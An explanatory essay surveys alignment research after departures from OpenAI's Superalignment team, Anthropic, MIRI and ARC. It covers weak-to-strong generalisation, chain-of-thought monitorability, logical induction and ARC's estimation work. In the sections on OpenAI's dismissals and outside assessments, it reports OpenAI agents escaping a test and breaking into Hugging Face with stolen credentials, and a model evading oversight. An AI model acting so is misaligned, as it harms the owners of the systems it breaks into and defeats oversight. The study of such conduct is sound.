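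Companies at the time mostly aligned their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they like more common. Leike and Sutskever expected this to stop working once models were much cleverer than the people rating them. They wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use a great deal of computing power to scale up its work. In AXRP's podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the interviewer summarised the plan as building a trustworthy automated researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem.

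The difficulty is in making the first such system trustworthy, for which the plan had three stages:

1. Train it on work that people find hard to judge. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems (scalable oversight), and the team would study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't (generalisation).
2. Check the result by automatically searching for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
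3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch them.

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came out in December 2023 and was about generalisation. A model at about the level of GPT-2, from 2019, stood in for the human supervisor. The researchers had it label examples, and then trained the far more capable GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that GPT-4 recovered:

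recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of questions right, and the strong model gets 90 percent after training on correct labels but 75 percent after training on the weak model's labels. The strong model has then recovered (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or half, of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model that supervised it but fell short of its full ability, ending up close to the level of GPT-3.5 once the researchers had also trained it to put more weight on its own answers.

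Sutskever and Leike encouraged outsiders to enter the field, telling successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that this was the time to switch. OpenAI later announced $10 million in grants for work outside the company. If the Superalignment team affected entry into the field, it was probably mainly by attracting people while it existed.

### Computing power that never arrived

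Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it had never received anything close to the promised share. The team had to rely on the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of it in the last year. The 20 percent referred to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more chips.

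Sutskever had effectively left well before May 2024. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and publicly regretted it when the staff rebelled. Altman came back, but Sutskever never returned to work, and Kahn's sources said he played no part in directing the team after that. Five of them said the shortage of computing power then got worse, while another said it had existed from the beginning. They thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win the argument over chips.

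This resembles Rosenblatt's position more than that of the 452 life scientists. Inside OpenAI, research on hypothetical future systems was a minority interest that competed with products for the same chips, and it needed a champion. The evidence comes largely from anonymous people who sympathised with the team, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power, and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

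Superalignment therefore left little for others to take over. When a scientist with large grants dies, other applicants can compete for the money, but Superalignment had no reserved supply of chips to give up, and whatever it had been using presumably went back into OpenAI's general budget.

### Where the people and the programme went

When Leike resigned, OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. On 28 May 2024, Leike announced that he had joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. He said he was excited to "continue the superalignment mission" with a new team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research (Fortune, 2024). Scalable oversight and generalisation made up the first stage of the 2023 plan, and automated research was its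 goal.

Anthropic already had people working on scalable oversight. According to Data Phoenix, they were expected to report to Leike as his team took shape. So he took over existing research, and it isn't clear how much more of it Anthropic did because he came.

John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, took over its alignment work after Leike and followed him to Anthropic that August, but stayed only about six months. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who helped write the weak-to-strong paper, also went to Anthropic, where he was still working on the central idea of the Superalignment plan in 2026.

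Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, cite Leike and Sutskever's plan and test a limited version of it. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in a smaller model. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the scores on safety tests to improve it. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same tests. Their methods did worse than the agents' best ones, and starting the agents from human ideas did not help.

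The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who had a day at most and were competing with the agents' best attempts. A bigger limitation is that all ten faults have public tests that show whether a fix works. The 2023 plan needed automated researchers for problems where people can't easily tell good work from bad. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and consider such problems more dangerous to hand over to AI. In September 2026, when more than three of the plan's four years had passed, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

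In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, who had also worked at OpenAI. They said the company would develop safety and capabilities together and that its only product would be a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion within three months. The founders published no technical agenda at launch, so it is unclear whether Sutskever took up a different approach to alignment or continued his earlier one with new money.

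At least one member left research altogether. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, which he denied. He later started an investment fund.

### What OpenAI worked on afterwards

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's criticisms by describing how the company would approach safety. Kahn took this to mean that they planned to put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work on making future models safe.

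The most prominent new line of research at OpenAI was about chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that newer models write out before they answer. A model that is planning to cheat or cause harm may write this down, and a monitor, usually another model, can catch it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called this a "new and fragile opportunity". Its 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and several of the people who left in 2026.

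In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released some of OpenAI's monitorability tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Their score, g-mean², multiplies the share of bad behaviour that a monitor catches by the share of innocent behaviour it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80 percent of the bad behaviour and leaves 90 percent of the innocent behaviour alone scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it leaves no innocent behaviour alone. One of the twelve researchers, Bowen Baker, had worked on the weak-to-strong paper, so at least one member of the old team took up the new subject without leaving the company.

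Researchers would very likely have taken up monitorability even if Leike had stayed. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length in September 2024, and until such models existed there was much less to monitor. The subject's growth after he left is therefore more like the growth of machine learning after AlexNet than like the changes in a subfield after a star scientist dies.

OpenAI also hired Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni for this work. Both had spent years on AI safety, so they were not outsiders in the sense of the life-science study. Korbak had worked on aligning language models at Anthropic, and Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

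On the available evidence, insiders continued the Superalignment programme at another company, while people already in alignment research started something new at OpenAI. There is no sign that researchers from other fields replaced those who left. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if Leike and Sutskever had stayed, because this is a single team with no comparison group.

### Benton's move to an evaluator

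Safety researchers kept leaving both companies. In February 2026, some publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. The departures that autumn drew much more attention.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team, where Hubinger had managed him, at the end of August. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading AI company to spend too little on safety, and that he was not singling out any one company. He thought that even holding AI progress to its current pace could help, but he doubted that governments would act while "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". He was therefore joining METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI systems.

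He complained about incentives and secrecy. He didn't object to the alignment methods Anthropic had chosen or suggest better ones. He moved from making models safer inside a company to checking companies' claims from outside, which changes how the work is divided more than which technical ideas get attention.

It is also much too early to see an effect on his old team. In the life sciences, outsiders took about five years to make up for the papers that collaborators had stopped writing. Anthropic's *Alignment* page, which lists work up to October 2026, covers training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and testing and overseeing its behaviour. Almost any change of approach would fit that description.

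### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute concerns two events from the preceding months. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

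The other event was the release of Astra, whose reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when it tried to evade oversight. The Next Web (2026) described a public argument about this in early September between people who had written the 2025 monitorability paper together. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, warned against "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

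Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) collects what each had written separately.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitorability; technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time |
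| Wang | Safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | Alignment tests; agreements between companies to keep models monitorable | Putting safety before OpenAI's near-term interests | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

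OpenAI gave fewer details. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the company said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not connect this with METR or Hugging Face.

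To some extent the two sides disagree about rules more than events. The researchers don't deny sharing information with outsiders as part of their work, and Wang says she opened the email. They argue that OpenAI was still making up its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. They deny leaking information about Astra to the press, and say nobody asked them about a board-level memo they were rumoured to have shared. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the text of the policies or the findings of the investigation.

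The letter mentions no new jobs for any of the three. Its writers were more concerned about the people still at OpenAI, who they said had become afraid to speak up and to work with outside organisations. The writers are hardly neutral witnesses, but if they are right, a dismissal may deter others from the same kind of work, whereas a star's death ends whatever deterrence the star exerted.

### Outside assessors

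OpenAI brought in outside organisations to do related work. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) said that Apollo would send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They would study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal this. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire would analyse models' internal workings. Much of this continues work on subjects Korbak and Balesni had studied, and it also resembles the checks in the Superalignment plan.

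Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September, before the three were dismissed. The access they received was narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. When approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo's staff must inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

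Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying it can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments but thought they fell well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It is unclear whether the terms would have been more generous without the dispute over Korbak's contacts with METR.

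These assessors work outside OpenAI, but most of their ideas are already familiar to its researchers. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, both helped write the 2025 monitorability paper, as did Korbak, Balesni, Wang, Benton, Hubinger and Pachocki. By the life-science study's standard they would all count as collaborators, so members of the same circle hire, dismiss and assess one another. Signing a position paper with 40 other people is a much weaker tie than running experiments together, but counting everyone outside the company as an outsider would still greatly exaggerate how much new thinking these changes brought in.

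### Public attention after Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation drew the most public attention, though he was not an alignment researcher. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text and other data. On 8 September 2026 he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine. But he believed that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, and he was leaving the industry.

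Hubinger agreed with Coxon in a reply and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

Coxon's standing had little to do with this. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, points out that researchers had been quitting over safety for years without much notice. He thinks news of this resignation spread because the Hugging Face break-in and AI's recent successes in mathematics had already made people uneasy. The *Wall Street Journal* also had an exclusive story ready, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert's explanation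 is plausible, but he wrote it within two days of the resignation and relied partly on guesses about who had coordinated with whom.

Collins's attention space concerns attention among researchers, not the public. A newspaper reader who learns that some researchers fear extinction has not formed a view on scalable oversight. The argument after Coxon's resignation was mostly about how likely extinction is and whether governments should slow AI down. People can change their minds about both without any alignment researcher changing research topic.

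Public alarm could still affect research indirectly, by bringing in money and recruits, but there is no particular reason to expect these to go to neglected approaches. New recruits may well choose work they have heard of, at organisations that are hiring, much as the newcomers in Martins's simulation mostly chose whichever theory was already popular. Testing this would require tracking grants, job offers and paper topics for several years.

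Benton had already left Anthropic when Coxon resigned, and he had planned to write about his decision later. Coxon's resignation made him want to explain it sooner. This small connection is the clearest so far between the resignation and anyone's work in alignment.

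## Theoretical alignment research after its leading figures changed course

Some leading alignment theorists have stepped back from the work that made them known, whereas the researchers who left the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly kept their views about how to align AI. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, came to doubt that their kind of theory would produce results in time, and turned to policy. Paul Christiano left the theory group he had founded for a government post in 2024, then returned in 2026.

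When a leading figure steps back, other theorists may find it easier to set their own agendas. But the work may also lose the person who raised money for it and defended it, as neural network research did when Rosenblatt died. Few people work on alignment theory, so such a loss could do it real harm.

### Agent foundations

MIRI's best-known research, agent foundations, is the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner or decision-maker would work. Its supporters think people need this understanding to make a very capable AI system pursue the goals they intend.

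One problem in theoretical alignment research is logical uncertainty. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of π would sensibly say it has a 50 percent chance of being even. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this answer. It assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from the definition of π, including that digit, so the probability has to be 0 or 1. An AI system deciding whether to trust a modified copy of itself would face the same difficulty, because it couldn't work through everything the copy might calculate.

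In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors at MIRI proposed logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or disproved. Their algorithm treats each statement as a share that pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and uses the share's price as the probability. It sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits. Suppose it kept charging 60 cents for shares in statements that very distant digits of pi are even. A trader could sell these shares, pay out a dollar about half the time and gain 10 cents per share on average. So the price has to settle near 50 cents, unless there is a quick way to work out the digits. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it showed that the problem could be solved.

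### MIRI's reasons for changing course

MIRI (2024) explained its turn to policy in a strategy update that January, which also described its earlier changes of direction.

| Period | MIRI's main focus |
|---|---|
| From 2000 | Building smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible |
| From about 2003 | Alignment |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities concerned with threats to humanity's survival |
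| 2013 to 2016 | Agent foundations, and helping the wider alignment field to get started |
| 2017 to 2020 | A new, engineering-heavy set of alignment projects |
| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for better plans |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

Agent foundations was therefore MIRI's main focus for only about four years. MIRI kept the team the same size in 2021 and 2022 but did not try to expand it. By then MIRI's leaders had also given up on the projects that replaced agent foundations. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, wrote in December 2020 that this work had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder, had enough hope in it to continue.

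The 2024 update gives two main reasons for putting policy first. First, MIRI thought alignment research, including its own, had made very little progress compared with what was needed, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Second, politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. It now hoped for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

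MIRI said it would continue technical research at a lower priority. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should find ways to make humans more intelligent before attempting technical alignment at all. In a footnote to the update, their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the overall choice. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theory useful to regulators.

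MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that it was still supporting various technical research programmes. Two months later, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become more doubtful that such work would produce significant results in time. Senior managers had considered redirecting the team's research, or keeping the team as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

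Soares and Yudkowsky's objection was about time, so it applied to almost any slow theoretical work and gave theorists of every kind a reason to stay away. By contrast, a scientist who abandons one theory as mistaken may leave people readier to try another. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* predicted that MIRI would fail to gain much political influence but "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". Nobody has measured whether that prediction came true.

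At least one MIRI employee looks back on the team as a success. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Duncan Sabien called it a "slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency elsewhere in AI. He was giving his personal opinion while defending his employer's record to possible donors.

### Who continued the work

When the team closed, its members gained freedom but lost their salaries. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. Much of his research time that year had gone into the discussions that led to the closure, and then into grant and job applications. He was mostly taking a break from worrying about money so that he could think about research again.

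This is some evidence that MIRI's change of course let others set their own agendas, since its leaders had considered redirecting the team, and the team's members could now choose their own problems. But the members had already been working on agent foundations, and the change immediately left Demski with less time for research. MIRI presumably spent the money it saved on its new priorities and not on other theorists.

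Other theorists used different mathematics, but they had started before the team left. Vanessa Kosoy published her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018, while she was a research associate at MIRI. She studies agents that learn from experience and looks for guarantees about their regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned. An agent that explores freely might do something irreversible before it learns better, so Kosoy also studies how an agent could learn safely with advice. Much of her mathematics deals with worlds too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe exactly.

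By 2021 John Wentworth, an independent researcher, was developing the natural abstraction hypothesis, using tools largely from information theory. The hypothesis holds that very different minds would learn to summarise the world using many of the same concepts. For example, the temperature of a gas helps predict how it will affect things far away, while the position of each molecule hardly matters. If the hypothesis is right, people might be able to find familiar concepts inside an AI system and refer to them when specifying its goals.

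Singular learning theory is the clearest case of mathematics from outside. The Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it from algebraic geometry, with no connection to MIRI. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, helped bring it into alignment research, and in 2023 he and others founded a research group, Timaeus, to pursue it. According to the theory, a Bayesian learner that has seen n examples favours the solution with the lowest value of

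nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average error per example and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a crude solution has an error of 0.11 and a complexity of 10, while a better one has an error of 0.10 and a complexity of 50. After 1,000 examples the crude solution scores about 179 and the better one 445, so the learner favours the crude one. After 100,000 examples the scores are about 11,115 and 10,576, and the preference reverses. Networks trained by ordinary methods aren't exactly Bayesian, but if they change in a similar way, safety tests done before such a switch may say little about the model afterwards.

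None of these lines of research can be a result of the 2024 departures. Kosoy had MIRI's support, which suggests that the institute was helping a different kind of theory rather than crowding it out. This weakens the argument that the newer lines followed from Soares and Yudkowsky stepping back in 2017, when they moved on to other projects. MIRI may still have made entry harder through secrecy, since outsiders can't build on results they haven't seen. Sabien says the institute adopted a policy years ago of keeping research private by default because it feared speeding up the development of dangerous AI.

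People can still enter the field without MIRI. MATS, a fellowship programme that matches new alignment researchers with mentors, has a theory track that includes agent foundations. It says strong candidates have come from mathematics, theoretical physics, computer science, formal philosophy and economics. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, includes learning theory among the research areas of its Alignment Project. These suggest continuing interest, but they don't show whether more people entered after 2024 than before, or whether the departures affected how many did.

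The evidence suggests that agent foundations research, as MIRI practised it, suffered mainly from losing a patron. The organised team disbanded, and at least one prominent member had trouble finding funding. Neighbouring approaches were already established by then.

### Christiano and the Alignment Research Center

Christiano led OpenAI's language model alignment team before founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. By July 2022, ARC had received over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. ARC's theory group worked separately from its evaluation group, which became METR.

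The theory group began with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, explains the problem with a model trained to predict what a bank's security camera will show, to help prevent robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict that the footage will look fine even though it has, in some sense, worked out that the footage is false. The visitor found the idea philosophically sensible but had trouble seeing what experiments it suggested for current models.

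ARC then looked for a mathematical way to explain a neural network's behaviour. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu wrote a paper about heuristic arguments, which give good estimates without proving anything. For example, a number near one million has about a 1 in 13.8 chance of being prime. If two such numbers that differ by 2 were independent, the chance of both being prime would be about 1 in 191. They aren't quite independent, since an odd number plus 2 is also odd. Correcting for connections of this kind raises the estimate to about 1 in 145. ARC wanted a general method for making such estimates and improving them when someone found a missed connection. It might then be able to use an explanation of why a model normally does well to detect when the model was doing well for a different reason, such as a tampered camera.

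Much of this plan depended on Christiano and Xu personally. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) describes how David Matolcsi, who worked on the theory from October 2023 to January 2025, volunteered to write about it for outsiders. He kept putting this off because he couldn't present the plans in a way that sounded right to the two of them, and he never fully understood their thinking. By the time he left, he had become very sceptical. If a full-time colleague had this much difficulty, people outside ARC would have found it harder still to contribute, even if nobody was hostile to newcomers.

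### ARC's research while Christiano was away

In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The following year, ARC's theorists adopted the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output better than one can by running it on random inputs. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Neyman wrote that the group was making theoretical progress faster than at any time since he first interned there in 2022, and he mostly credited the new goal.

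Neyman illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold. Suppose the conditions are independent and each has a one-in-a-million chance of holding. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one example by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ tries. Someone who knew how the system worked could estimate the three chances separately, using about three million tries in total, and multiply the estimates.

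ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, says roughly that every network has a fairly short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate its average output at least as well as sampling. In the simplest version, the algorithm may take about as long as running the network M on 1/ε² random inputs x, and its error must satisfy

(estimate − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M(x)]

Here E is the average, Var is the variance and ε sets the accuracy. The right-hand side is the expected squared error of ordinary sampling with the same number of inputs. An explanation could succeed just by containing the answer, so the full version requires good estimates on randomly chosen questions about the same network.

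The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and an algorithm tries 100 of them and gets an output of 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average output as 1. If the explanation predicts an average of 0 and contains no other information, a mechanistic algorithm should answer about 0.0001, because it corrects the prediction only for the inputs it has checked. This makes sense for a network that might behave well only when it detects a test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary one. To answer 1, the algorithm would need an explanation of why the network's outputs average 1.

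The main published success is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP is a simple neural network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The researchers start with the known distribution of the inputs and approximate, layer by layer, how the units' values are distributed, tracking averages, correlations and departures from a bell curve. For networks n units wide and an allowed error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². They proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. In experiments with networks 256 units wide, it beat sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

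These were untrained networks with random weights. Trained networks matter for safety, and ARC is much less sure how to explain them. Mike Winer, an ARC researcher, wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that they didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. They had also mostly set aside the idea of detecting good behaviour that happens for the wrong reasons.

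### Whether Christiano's absence made a difference

The timing fits the idea that a founder's absence frees others to change direction. The new goal also made the work easier to share with outsiders. Winer describes separate problems that ARC could give to academics who know a particular kind of function well. ARC has started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on ARC's algorithms, and outsiders can enter without first understanding Christiano's whole plan.

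But he remained partly involved. He is a joint senior author of the 2026 paper, and its main technique comes from an appendix to the paper he wrote with Neyman and Xu in 2022. Disappointing experimental results may explain the new direction better than his departure does. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton, another senior researcher at ARC, reported that methods using a language model's internal workings beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but that the best methods that ignored the internals did better still. The team then moved to theory about simpler networks.

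Christiano has welcomed the changes. Replying to Matolcsi in 2026, he said ARC had much clearer answers than a year earlier. ARC had been willing to leave some facts unexplained, such as how much a queen is worth in chess. Now it expects to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to learn from data only what depends on the outside world. He called these answers bolder and easier to prove wrong. He doesn't seem to have blocked such changes before he left, although colleagues may have found them easier to try without him in the office.

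There is little sign that ARC shrank because Christiano left. It had already paused hiring in January 2024, before he went into government. It also found new support from the Alignment Project, which helped fund Wu and colleagues. Even so, ARC remained tiny. In September 2026 it listed five full-time researchers, including Christiano but not Xu or Neyman.

Christiano is now executive director again, and Hilton has stayed as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says he came back partly because he thinks AI safety researchers undervalue this kind of work. He sees ARC's plan as a backup in case existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he thinks is 20 to 30 percent likely. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before then. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks its work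 might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

He expects the group to grow rapidly and is hiring someone to automate more of its research. Having a well-known founder back should make it easier to attract money and staff, though he also advises the government one day a week and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected with his former employer. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

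## Have neglected approaches to alignment gained from departures?

The departures from OpenAI, Anthropic, MIRI and ARC each have their own explanation, so finding out whether departures have made room for neglected approaches would take evidence from across the field, not from a single case.

A leading scientist's departure could open up a field in two ways. Newcomers could bring different ideas to the scientist's own line of work, as they did after the deaths of star life scientists. Or people and money could move to a rival line that the scientist's work had overshadowed. The second is closer to what people hope for when they talk about neglected approaches, but Azoulay and colleagues measured only the first.

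### How to measure an opening

The most direct evidence would be that people with no earlier tie to the person who left had started working on these approaches. The life-science studies treat anyone who shared even one paper with a scientist as a collaborator, but that rule would fail in alignment, where position papers can have many authors. Counting only papers with, say, ten or fewer authors might work better. It would also help to know whether people outside the leaver's circle had begun to cite the work and whether new funders had begun to pay for it.

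Each of these needs a comparison with similar lines of research that lost nobody, because nearly everything in the field is growing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of people doing technical AI safety research, a somewhat broader category than alignment, has grown by 21 percent a year. At that rate, a typical line would grow by 77 percent in three years even if departures had no effect.

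Here is the calculation with invented numbers.

| Outsiders' papers per year (invented figures) | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line whose leader left | 20 | 30 | × 1.5 |
| Similar lines that lost nobody, combined | 100 | 125 | × 1.25 |

If the first line had grown like the others, outsiders would have written 25 papers in it. They wrote 30, so the estimated effect of the departure is 30/25, a rise of 20 percent. But the counts are small. If they vary only by chance, as in a Poisson distribution, the standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is

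√(1/20 + 1/30 + 1/100 + 1/125) ≈ 0.32

while the logarithm of 1.2 is only 0.18. The 95 percent range runs from a fall of 36 percent to a rise of 124 percent.

A researcher would need about 24 departures like this one, each with its own comparison lines, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise of 20 percent. Detecting a rise of 8.6 percent, the size found in the life sciences, would take roughly 120.

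Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the departures are independent. Sutskever, Leike, Christiano and MIRI's agent foundations team all left in the first half of 2024. Anything else that happened that year, such as the release of the first reasoning models, would affect all the "after" figures. The research areas they left are also poor comparisons for one another, since each had lost people.

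Neither the field growth analysis nor the yearly reviews of the field include this calculation. Someone could start on it using the reviewers' published data, which include about 3,300 links to papers and posts.

### Headcounts by approach

Those reviews are the fullest source on individual approaches. For the third, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the compilers spent about two hours on each of some 70 approaches. They estimated staff in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time people as one. The table compares some of their estimates with those in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), for approaches that both editions describe in much the same way.

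| Approach | Staff, 2024 edition | Staff, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Training current models to behave better | 1,000+ | more than 500 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 10–50 | 2–20 |
| Sparse coding (a way of finding concepts inside a model) | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI (systems with mathematical safety guarantees) | 10–50 | 10–100 |
| ARC's heuristic explanations | 1–10 | 1–10 |
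| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 3 |
| Safety for brain-like AI | 1 | 1–5 |
| AE Studio's neglected approaches | 1–10 | 15 |

The top row shows how rough these figures are. Companies are very unlikely to have halved the number of people training their models to behave better, so most of the drop in that row must come from a change in how people were counted. The ranges are also wide. The head of one small theory group corrected his entry from "1-10" to 2 in the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*.

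The number of papers and posts in the reviews is also a poor measure of growth. It rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. If the field is growing by around 20 percent a year, as Arb Research also estimates, the 2025 count should have been about 360. The compilers acknowledge that they looked harder, which probably explains most of the increase.

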